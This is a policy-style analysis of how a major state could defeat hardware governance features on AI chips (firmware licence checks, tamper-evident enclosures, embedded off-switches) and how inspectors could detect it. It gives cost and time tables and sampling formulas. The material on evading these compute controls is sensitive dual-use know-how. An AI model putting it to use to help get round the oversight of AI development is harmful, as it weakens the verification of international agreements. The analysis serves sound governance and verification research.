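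The two records also concern different attacks. Jailbreaks rely mostly on software flaws, so their decline is evidence that careful engineering can prevent the easiest attacks. It is much weaker evidence that a phone's processor could withstand a laboratory willing to destroy dozens of them. The history of hardware security modules is more relevant to attackers who have physical access to the device. An agreement should assume that a major state could eventually extract the secrets of at least one AI chip, even if the manufacturer does its work well.

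A security feature that a state can eventually break may still last long enough to be useful. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that an AI chip has a working life of around three years and that a new generation arrives about every two. If a state needed two years to break the feature on one chip model, the chips it bought at the start would have about one year of use left, and the next generation would have a new design. They also suggest building important parts of the feature from reconfigurable logic, so that chips could differ and a successful attack would work on only some of them. However, a host state short of new chips could run its old ones for longer, and might have little choice under a strict agreement or export ban.

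## From one chip to a whole fleet

A state that breaks into a single AI chip can steal the data on it, but it can't train a large model with that chip alone. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that stealing data may take one compromised device, while getting round a licence may take thousands or millions. The work needed to compromise that many depends on whether the state's engineers can reuse what they got from the first chip.

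### Reusable attacks and per-chip attacks

Attackers can reuse flaws in firmware or circuits, shared secrets and stolen signing keys across many chips. Once they have a working attack based on one of these, compromising each extra chip takes little more than running a program.

Attackers have to repeat the work on every chip if they need to extract a secret unique to each one or make a physical change, such as cutting a wire with a focused ion beam.

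A defence that seems to protect each chip separately can still have a weakness that attackers can reuse across chips. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences. The key depends on the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall, so opening the enclosure destroys the key and the chip can no longer decrypt its firmware. But because all the chips run the same firmware, a state would need to get a decrypted copy only once, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

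The protection that per-chip keys give also depends on how carefully the verifier checks them. If the verifier has a list of the chips and questions each one separately, a state would need 100,000 private keys to fake the location of 100,000 chips. But one key may be enough if the verifier accepts an answer from any genuine chip.

### How long a fleet takes

Suppose a state has $S$ workstations, each with the equipment and staff to alter one chip at a time. If developing the method takes $D$ years, the state has $N$ chips, each chip takes $h$ station-hours and each station works $H$ hours a year, the total time in years is

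$$T=D+\frac{N\,h}{S\,H}$$

For a reusable attack, $h$ is close to zero and development takes nearly all the time. For a per-chip attack, the second term can be much larger than the first. The table assumes 100,000 chips and 200 stations that each run 6,000 hours a year, or 1.2 million station-hours in total. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any country's capacity.

| Station-hours per chip | Total station-hours | Time after development |
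|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 month |
| 10 | 1 million | 10 months |
| 40 | 4 million | 3.3 years |

One hour might be realistic if a technician only has to attach a ready-made device to the circuit board. Forty hours is a more natural guess if the technician has to open the chip's package and work on the silicon. No published measurement of either seems to exist for an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat the best secure enclosures now on sale, but say that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate. The calculation is therefore most sensitive to the work time per chip, which is the input outsiders know least about.

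Delay matters because AI chips become outdated. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. If the chips have three useful years left and the method is ready on the first day, a state that needs 40 hours per chip would get about 45% of the computing time an unlocked fleet would have provided. If developing the method takes the first year, the share falls to 20%. At one hour per chip, the shares are 99% and 65%.

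However, the state can start using altered chips before it has altered them all. Even at 40 hours per chip, the 200 stations would finish the first 10,000 in four months, and those may be enough for a training run that an agreement forbids.

The formula also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a fraction $s$ of attempts succeed and the rest ruin the chip, the state ends up with only $sN$ working chips. Petrie and Aarne list the success rate among the factors that determine whether a hardware attack scales, along with the availability of equipment and the time and cost of each change.

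The size of the enclosure can matter even more, because an attacker who opens a large one reaches all the chips inside. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging from one per chip to one around a whole rack, and say that large ones are probably quicker to design and deploy. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,390 racks. If the enclosure were the only obstacle and each rack took 40 hours, the 200 stations would finish in about 17 days instead of 3.3 years.

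### Petrie's off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading up to 10,000 small off-switches, called security blocks, through a chip to make the number of hours per chip as large as possible. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and control a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip.

Every block keeps its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit and, if the signature is genuine, increases its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. Disconnecting the chip from the internet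 doesn't prevent this, because the block needs no "off" signal to stop.

An old licence is useless because the block will have generated a new number. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, renewed their licences twice a day for five years, the chance that a block's next number would match one the issuer had already licensed would be about 1 in $10^{25}$.

Petrie says in one place that an attacker would have to get past every block, and in another that disabling most of them would be enough. Even if most is enough, a chip with 10,000 blocks needs at least 5,001 edits. If each edit took 10 minutes, which is probably a generous assumption, a single chip would take about 830 hours. The 200 stations would need 69 years to unlock 100,000 chips. To finish in one year, the state would need about 14,000 stations.

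The attacker also has to avoid damaging the chip. If each edit has an independent chance $q$ of leaving the rest of the circuit intact, the chance that the chip survives them all is

$$q^{5001}$$

At a 99.9% success rate per edit, fewer than 1% of chips would survive, compared with about 61% at 99.99%. Petrie tries to lower $q$ by placing the security transistors right beside the ones that do the essential work. The blocks could also contain several copies of the allowance counter, so that disabling a block would take more than one edit.

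These numbers describe a design that, as Ansari notes, nobody has manufactured or tested against physical attacks. A more recent paper, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), simulates controls that slow a chip by restricting its memory system, and some of them cut performance by up to 80%. But it assumes that an attacker can't alter the hardware on the chip, which is what a host state would try to do.

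### Ways round the off-switch

A state that faced 5,001 edits per chip would look for an attack that needs no edits. One logical flaw could be enough, and Petrie considers two possible flaws. One would let the state use a licence twice, and the other would let it run programs on parts of the chip that no block controls.

Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one chip. One variant replaces the random number with a counter in permanent memory. Another uses a secret key that the block shares with the licence issuer. A third uses no cryptography and instead requires some bits of a long stored secret. If the main design and the three variants each made up a quarter of the blocks, a flaw in one design would leave three-quarters of the blocks working.

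The last two variants store secrets on the chip, which brings back a problem that the main design avoids. Petrie recommends giving each block its own secret, so that reading one doesn't unlock the rest. But the issuer then needs a copy of every secret, and a thief could steal the whole list, much as GCHQ and the NSA collected SIM card keys.

Theft of the issuer's signing key would be worse, since the thief could produce unlimited licences for every block that accepts that key. Petrie suggests storing keys in hardware security modules, requiring several independent parties to approve each use, and giving different batches of chips different keys. These precautions are sensible but conflict somewhat with building the public key into the circuit. This stops an attacker from easily replacing the key, but it also stops the manufacturer from easily doing so if someone steals the private key. Using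 a different key for each batch would presumably mean changing at least one of the masks that print the chip.

The state could also compromise the blocks before the chips leave the factory. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips. Petrie proposes destructively inspecting a sample of chips, but this can miss altered doping and swaps between look-alike cells.

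Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that must resist side-channel attacks and fault injection. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that such defences take up a lot of space, and the circuit that checks signatures already needs about 36,000 transistors. The objection is weaker for the main design than for the variants that store secrets, because the main design has no secrets to leak, but every block still needs protection against fault injection.

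The designer could probably make the blocks larger. If each had 120,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use about 1.5% of the H100's transistors instead of 0.5%. The more basic uncertainty is whether the blocks would work as intended.

Petrie designed the system mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case. The design gives good reason to expect that a host state's engineers would not try to unlock a fleet by editing wires. It gives much less assurance about flaws, stolen keys and compromised factories.

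### The chance of discovery

A state that wants to appear compliant has to worry about inspectors as well as time. If it has altered a fraction $f$ of its chips and inspectors examine $n$ chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For a 95% chance, inspectors need to check roughly $3/f$ chips, where $f$ is the fraction altered, so they need 3,000 if the state has altered one chip in 1,000. Checking a seal doesn't destroy the chip, so inspectors can check more chips than they could take apart. They can also spread the checks over several visits. If 1% of the chips were altered and stayed in place, four visits a year with 100 chips each would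 give a 98% chance of finding one.

The required sample is likely to grow. Shavit explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that as chips become more powerful and training methods more efficient, inspectors need more samples to police a model of the same ability. A state whose chips are twice as fast needs half as many for the same training run. If $f$ falls from 1% to 0.5%, the sample has to grow from 300 to about 600.

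These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, the chance of finding at least one in 300 inspections would drop from 95% to 78%. They could make up for that by doubling the sample. But if the state could open and reseal the enclosure without the inspectors' tests ever detecting it, no sample would be large enough.

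Inspectors also have to choose chips unpredictably. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how nuclear inspectors use random sampling and short-notice visits so that a state can't clear away the evidence or cheat only with items it knows they will ignore. In an AI data centre, a state would also have an excuse for missing chips, because hardware often fails. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A state that needed a few dozen chips for laboratory work could report them as broken. Inspectors could reduce this risk by asking for the broken chips.

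### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari argues for tamper evidence by distinguishing three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid licence fees will mostly use software tricks, and well-funded criminals may physically attack a few chips. Ansari thinks the hardware can make cheating more expensive than compliance for both groups. States have the laboratories to defeat almost any protection on a single chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to edit or probe thousands. Against states, then, the hardware only has to ensure that large-scale tampering leaves evidence.

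The model for tamper-evident chip enclosures is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts nuclear material in sealed, tamper-indicating containers, and inspectors examine the seals when they visit. If a seal is intact, the agency can rely on its earlier count of what is inside. The seals are hard to counterfeit, so a state can't simply replace a broken one. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough to check compliance, and expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler and faster to develop than ones that disable the chip.

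This is a reasonable standard for slow physical attacks by a state that wants to keep its reputation. But Ansari's claim about economics is more convincing if an attack takes 830 hours per chip than if it takes one hour, and some physical attacks may turn out to be quick. Tamper evidence also helps little against reusable attacks. If engineers open one chip, find a flaw and exploit it with software on the other 99,999, inspectors who examine 300 enclosures have a 0.3% chance of choosing the one with a broken seal. They would then have to rely on attestation, which the state might be able to fake using the same flaw.

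Inspectors also can't sample chips they don't know about. If a state keeps its altered chips in an undeclared building, $f$ is zero at every site the inspectors visit, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect secret data centres to be hard to detect, partly because a state could spread a training run over many small sites. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. That would work better for new chips than for chips that have already been smuggled, and a state that makes its own chips could leave some out of the records.

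Finally, a state may not care whether anyone sees the damage. It could develop its method in secret on a few chips and then alter the rest openly, so other governments would get warning only of the second stage. At one hour per chip, 200 stations would finish in a month. If inspectors came every three months, the state might have two months of unrestricted computing before they found out. At 40 hours per chip, other governments would have years to respond, although the first few thousand chips would be ready much sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that investigators would learn of a problem when the signal stopped.

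For a promise about future behaviour, such as a training cap that a state might later regret, Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Its sensors would run on a battery in case the attacker cut the power. The enclosure could destroy the circuit by discharging a capacitor, or permanently change thousands of tiny connections that the chip needs to work. If the enclosure disabled the chip in half of all attempts, a state that attacked 100,000 chips would be left with 50,000 working ones.

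Governments would need persuading to fill their data centres with chips that can destroy themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the tamper detector entirely separate from the processor that communicates with the outside, so that a foreign government could not set it off remotely. The host state's engineers would presumably want to take some of the chips apart to check this.

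## What a major state would need: people, money and time

A government negotiating an AI agreement would want to know how long the chips' governance features could resist attack by the state that has the chips. Published work gives little indication of this. Most of it ranks attackers by their resources, or describes the attacker a defence should withstand, without estimating how long that attacker would need to succeed.

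### What the published judgements measure

CNAS matches defences to how adversarial the setting is. Its estimate of 18 months to four years is for leading firms to build better protection, not for a state to defeat it. Ansari quotes RAND's 2024 paper on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which found that the security features of current AI chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for clouds where several customers share a machine.

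RAND's ranking of attackers comes from work on another problem, the theft of model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
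| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 | 1 year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The classes describe only attackers, so they don't show whether an OC4 team could defeat an AI chip within the year the class allows. The budgets are also rough. OC4 allows $100,000 per person, while the NSA's programme for breaking security products had about $165,000 per post in 2012. RAND's experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, and their views on physical attacks varied especially widely.

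The $1 billion in Petrie's off-switch proposal is also the assumed budget of a hypothetical attacker, not an estimate of what a successful attack would cost. Petrie adds that a state might have secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses or a role in making the chip.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, assume an OC5 attacker with physical access and possibly billions of dollars to spend. They consider current chips "likely insecure" against such an attacker, partly because the chips don't appear to have been tested extremely rigorously. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* warns that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key. The *Summary* is an informal summary of the earlier paper, so it shouldn't count as a second assessment.

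Petrie does give one actual time to defeat, for the off-switch variant that uses no cryptography. Each security block shares 10,000 secret bits with the licence issuer, and every licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper could know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. At one guess a second, that takes

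$$2^{25}\ \text{seconds}\approx 1\ \text{year}$$

That year is the only published estimate, and it depends on whether the attacker can keep asking the block to pick again, which the proposal doesn't settle. If the attacker can, about one request in 6,500 will involve no more than 12 unknown bits, which 4,096 guesses would cover. At one request a second, the whole attack would take about three hours. A block that kept its request until someone answered it would prevent this.

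### The five attack-potential factors

Common Criteria, the international standard that governments use to certify security products, has a more systematic way to describe an attack. Evaluators give it points on five factors:

- time, from under a day to more than six months
- expertise, from a layman to experts in several fields
- knowledge of the product, from public information to closely guarded design secrets
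- access, meaning how hard it is to get the product and work on it undisturbed
- equipment, from standard tools to several kinds of custom-built instrument.

The total is the attack potential, and a certified product should resist attacks up to a stated level. The smart-card version scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. This distinction is even more useful for AI chips, because a state may have 100,000 of them.

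The scale stops well short of what a state could do. In the general version, any attack that takes more than six months gets 19 points for time, and experts in several fields add 8. An attack with 25 points or more is beyond the highest level that a certificate covers. A seven-month project by a mixed team of specialists would therefore exceed that level with 27 points, even without counting its equipment. A certificate at the top level is good evidence that a product can resist criminals, but little evidence that it can resist a government with three years to work on it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest auditing AI hardware against standards tailored to it, modelled on FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic equipment. Such a standard would need extra levels at the top.

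Access costs a host state almost nothing, and money can buy most equipment. Expertise is scarcer, and the state must either steal the knowledge it needs or have a role in the design. The time needed depends on these four factors and on luck.

### An estimate for three designs

The estimates below are this report's own. They are rough judgements, and the published evidence doesn't support anything more precise. They assume that the state openly wants to run 100,000 chips without permission, has no inside help and starts from public information. The method is ready after $D$ years, and the state then applies it to every chip, so the total time follows the fleet formula with the same 200 workstations. The cost is

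$$C=P\,D\,w+E+N\,h\,c$$

where $P$ is the number of developers, $w$ is the cost of one for a year, $E$ is spending on equipment and ruined chips, $N$ is the number of chips, $h$ is the station-hours each chip needs and $c$ is the cost of a station-hour. The value of $w$ is $250,000, roughly the NSA's 2012 figure adjusted for inflation. At 1,700 working hours a year, that makes $c$ about $150. Running all 200 stations would take about 700 technicians.

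| Design | Estimate | Developers | Equipment and ruined chips | Development | Hours per chip | Deployment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence check | Low | 10 | $1.5 million | 3 months | About 0 | Under 1 month | $2 million |
| | Central | 30 | $5 million | 9 months | About 0 | Under 1 month | $11 million |
| | High | 100 | $40 million | 2 years | 10 | 10 months | $240 million |
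| Root of trust in an enclosure | Low | 50 | $30 million | 1 year | About 0 | Under 1 month | $40 million |
| | Central | 150 | $125 million | 2.5 years | 10 | 10 months | $370 million |
| | High | 400 | $450 million | 5 years | 40 | 3.3 years | $1.6 billion |
| Distributed off-switch | Low | 80 | $40 million | 18 months | About 0 | Under 1 month | $70 million |
| | Central | 300 | $200 million | 4 years | About 0 | Under 1 month | $500 million |
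| | High | 400 | $450 million | 5 years | 830 | 69 years | $13 billion |

**The firmware licence check.** *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a manufacturer could add licences to chips like the H100 with a firmware update. Each licence is for one chip, has its own number and allows a set amount of use. In the paper's example, a licence allows $10^{15}$ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip counts its cycles, stops when it reaches the limit, and records the licence number so that nobody can use the licence again. Petrie guesses that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

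Secure boot stops the state from loading its own firmware, and a counter that only goes up stops it from loading versions older than a set minimum. But as Petrie points out, if the manufacturer ever signs a release with a serious flaw, chips last updated before that release can run it indefinitely. A host state can keep its chips on old firmware and wait for a flawed release. The low estimate assumes that a small team quickly finds such a flaw, as researchers did in AMD's server processors.

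Tarnovsky spent six months working alone on the Infineon chip. The central estimate allows more people and time because an H100 is newer and far more complicated. About half the 30 people would analyse firmware, and the rest would be specialists in fault injection, side channels and electronics. They would need a good electronics laboratory and occasional use of an electron microscope. In the high estimate, they find no usable flaw and have to fit every chip with a device that disturbs its start-up check. The attack on Nvidia's Tegra X2 suggests this could work, but nobody has published such an attack on an H100.

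**The root of trust in an enclosure.** In this design, the chip keeps its keys in a hardened module, and a sensor-lined enclosure erases them if someone breaks in. No such product exists for AI chips, so the evidence comes from hardware security modules and smart cards. The cooling and fast links that Reuel and colleagues mention have to pass through the enclosure's wall, and an attacker might get in through any of these openings.

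The low estimate assumes that the team opens a few enclosures, reads the firmware and finds a flaw that it can exploit on all the chips. In the central estimate, the team must open each enclosure without setting off its sensors, at 10 hours per chip. The 150 developers, all working on one chip, would equal about three-quarters of the staff of the NSA's whole programme in 2012. They would include netlist analysts, packaging engineers, cryptographers and people who can strip and image chips, and they would need several electron microscopes, ion beams and laser systems. The high estimate uses 40 hours per chip. Neither figure for hours was measured, and the costs leave out chips that the technicians ruin during deployment.

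**The distributed off-switch.** A security block of 40,000 transistors has about 10,000 gates, twice as many as the iPhone chip that Klix and colleagues analysed, so understanding one block is manageable. The low estimate assumes that all the blocks share one design and that this design has a logical flaw. The central estimate assumes that the blocks use several designs and that the state must find flaws in most of them. Nobody has built the off-switch, so this central estimate is the weakest in the table.

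If the blocks have no usable flaw, the state has to edit more than 5,000 of them on every chip, which accounts for the 69 years in the table. Petrie notes that the common gallium ion beam can't resolve the features of chips below 7 nm, so even ten minutes per edit may be optimistic. Buying the 14,000 stations needed to finish in one year, at an assumed $1 million each, would raise the total cost to about $27 billion. The whole fleet would be worth about $5 billion at roughly $400,000 per eight-chip server, as in the Malaysian seizure, so no government would pay five times that to unlock it.

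On RAND's scale, the central estimate for the firmware check is close to the cost of an ordinary OC4 operation, which leading states can afford many times a year. The central estimate for the enclosure falls between OC4 and OC5. Only the high estimates for the enclosure and the off-switch exceed OC5's $1 billion.

### The most sensitive inputs

The results for the firmware check and the off-switch depend most on whether the team finds a reusable flaw. In the high estimate for the firmware check, for example, $150 million of the $240 million pays for technicians to fit devices, work that a reusable flaw would make unnecessary. The enclosure's costs are spread more evenly. The next table starts from the enclosure's central estimate of $370 million and 3.3 years and changes one input at a time.

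| Input | Range | Total cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per chip | 0 to 40 | $220 million to $820 million | 2.5 to 5.8 years |
| Equipment and ruined chips | $30 million to $450 million | $270 million to $690 million | 3.3 years |
| Developers | 50 to 400 | $310 million to $530 million | 3.3 years |
| Development time | 1 to 5 years | $310 million to $460 million | 1.8 to 5.8 years |

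Hours per chip affect the cost most, and development time affects the schedule slightly more than hours per chip do. The table treats the number of developers and the development time as independent. This is unrealistic, because a team of 50 would probably take longer than a team of 400, but the larger team wouldn't be eight times as fast, because much of the work has to happen in order.

A state could also shorten deployment by buying more stations. With 600 stations instead of 200, the high estimate for the enclosure would fall from 8.3 years to 6.1. The state couldn't shorten development in the same way, because it can't schedule when researchers will find a flaw.

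RAND warns that estimates of this kind overstate the cost to states, because a state that already has the laboratories and staff pays only for the extra work. A country with a mature chip-analysis programme would therefore spend less on equipment. It would save less on technicians' hours, because few countries have 700 people available to open chip packages.

Researchers could get better evidence on both time inputs. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's AI chips. If the organisers also recorded how long each team worked and how many chips it ruined, this would give the first real data on how long these chips withstand attack.

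### Inside help, stolen files and early preparation

An initial advantage for the state affects the three designs differently. The times in the table are central estimates, counted from the day the state breaks the agreement, except in the first two rows, which count from the day it decides to begin.

| Circumstance | Firmware check | Enclosure | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 10 months | 3.3 years | 4 years |
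| Stolen design files and source code | 5 months | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Method ready in advance | Under 1 month | 10 months | Under 1 month |
| State controls the designer | Weeks | Weeks | Weeks |

Stolen files save a year on the enclosure because the team can skip most of the imaging and netlist work, but they don't reduce the hours per chip. Theft may also be the cheapest step. Rohlf (2024), a security specialist who doubts that hardware governance will work, expects states to target the source code where developers write it and the engineers' own devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts at a 2025 workshop worried most about recruitment, careless talk and similar human weaknesses. The experts were discussing AI companies' research secrets, but a chip designer's employees have the same weaknesses.

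A stolen signing key would be more useful to a state than a stolen design. The manufacturer's key would cut the time in the firmware row to weeks, and the licence issuer's key would do the same for any design that accepts the issuer's licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of an approved group of regulators. That would protect the licences, but not the firmware unless the manufacturer's signature gets similar protection.

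If the state controls the chip's designer, the estimates don't apply, because the designer can sign a release that skips the checks or build in a bypass. "Weeks" in the table is the time needed to roll out the change.

Preparation is the most important advantage a state can gain on its own. A government that signs an agreement in good faith can still fund a small team to study the chips, if only to check them for back doors. If relations break down three years later, the team may already have a finished method, leaving only deployment. Even for the enclosure, at 10 hours per chip, 200 stations would finish the first 10,000 chips in a month.

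A state can also prepare by saving up unused licences. To prevent this, Petrie recommends that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones. The safest way for a chip to record that use is to blow fuses that it can never restore, but a current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, each licence has to last about 18 days to cover five years. A state that left the agreement just after a renewal could therefore run its chips legally for about 18 days and use the time to begin altering them.

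### The price of secrecy

Working in secret adds far more time for a state that has to open chips than for one that has a reusable flaw. A hidden workshop might have 20 stations rather than 200. At 10 hours per chip, it would need more than eight years to alter the whole fleet, or five months to alter 5,000 chips. If those 5,000 chips, 5% of the fleet, stayed in declared data centres, inspectors who examined 60 enclosures would have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one that had been altered. The state would therefore have to make each enclosure look untouched, which could easily double the hours.

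A state that uses a reusable software flaw has no workshop to hide. The extra work is in making the altered chips report a workload they aren't running, in a way that is consistent with their power use and network traffic. A reasonable guess is that this adds six months to a year for a firmware check on current chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages, so a state would have good reason to pay for it.

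Verifiers can make such attacks harder by relying less on keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. In small tests, their method recognised the same GPU with up to 100% accuracy. A state that had copied a key to another computer would then also have to imitate the chip's physical differences. Small tests can't show how hard this imitation would be for a well-equipped laboratory, or whether the method could still tell chips apart in a fleet of 100,000.

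### How far AI assistance changes the estimate

By 2026, AI systems were finding serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and could do in hours some work that takes a specialist weeks. MIRI lists threats from highly capable AI among the main difficulties for verification, but does not estimate their effect on chips.

The effect depends on how much of the project consists of reading and testing code. If that share is $a$ and AI makes it $k$ times faster, the development time falls from $D$ to

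$$D\left(1-a+\frac{a}{k}\right)$$

Suppose $k$ is 5. If code makes up 70% of the work on the firmware check, development time falls from nine months to four. If code makes up 30% of the work on the enclosure, development time falls from 2.5 years to 1.9, and the 10 months of deployment don't change. However large $k$ became, the enclosure would still need 1.75 years of development, because the other 70% of the work involves specimens, instruments and trial and error. AI might find a logical flaw in the off-switch sooner, but it wouldn't speed up ion-beam cutting.

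The shares and the speed-up are guesses, and a speed-up measured on ordinary software may not carry over fully. An AI system can test an ordinary program thousands of times a minute on any computer, but a chip's security firmware is often encrypted, has no public source code and runs properly only on the chip. The state has to physically extract the firmware before AI can help much. Stolen files would remove this obstacle. Engineers write a chip's logic as code, so an AI system could search stolen design files for mistakes much as it searches software. Theft and AI assistance together would therefore save more time than the sum of what each would save alone.

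Manufacturers can run the same searches before they sell a chip, and they have the source code, but at some point they have to ship. A host state can keep a chip on its 2026 firmware and search that firmware again in 2027 and 2028 with better AI systems. This advantage is likely to grow as long as AI systems keep improving. It is the main reason to treat the central estimate for the firmware check as too long.

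### Whether delay and cost are enough

Rohlf thinks designers should assume a state will find and exploit any flaw in the mechanism. He expects a state that can buy large numbers of the chips to be capable of fault injection and side-channel attacks, and says obfuscating the firmware guarantees nothing. He thinks a government evading export controls would invest far more than anyone spends on jailbreaking an iPhone, so the iPhone's good record doesn't reassure him. He concludes that the implementation must be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

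Ansari and Petrie set a lower standard. Ansari asks only that large-scale tampering by a state leave evidence. Petrie argues that the off-switch reverses the defender's usual disadvantage. An attacker on a computer network needs to succeed only once, but someone unlocking a chip has to get past thousands of blocks without breaking anything.

Rohlf asks for a design in which the resources needed for an attack grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, and Petrie is trying to provide one. They disagree about whether engineers can build it without leaving a reusable flaw. The published attacks support Rohlf's position on current chips, because small teams have repeatedly found flaws in certified products. They can't show whether a design that nobody has built would have a reusable flaw.

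How much delay is enough depends on what the agreement has to prevent. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to multiply the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. For a run that would take 100 days on unrestricted chips, the central estimates fall far short of that. The firmware check would make the run take about four times as long, the enclosure 13 times and the off-switch 16 times. If the state had its method ready in advance, the firmware check would add less than a third to the run's length. Only an off-switch without a usable flaw would meet the 100-fold threshold, making the run take about 270 times as long.

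Scher and Thiergart accept that weaker measures can be useful in combination, and a factor of 100 is more than many agreements would need. If other governments notice a violation within weeks, even a 10-month deployment gives them time to cut off chip supplies, negotiate or respond in kind. The central estimate for the enclosure is also longer than the roughly three years for which an AI chip is most useful. A state that had prepared in advance would still need the 10 months for the enclosure, but almost no time for the firmware check.

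At $370 million, unlocking the enclosures would add about 7% to the price of a $5 billion fleet, which a determined government would pay. Making them more expensive to unlock helps only until another source of computing becomes cheaper. Rohlf notes that a state will take the shortest path, which is to use chips without the mechanism unless every sufficiently powerful chip carries it. A state that can smuggle older chips or make its own has little reason to spend five years unlocking an enclosure.
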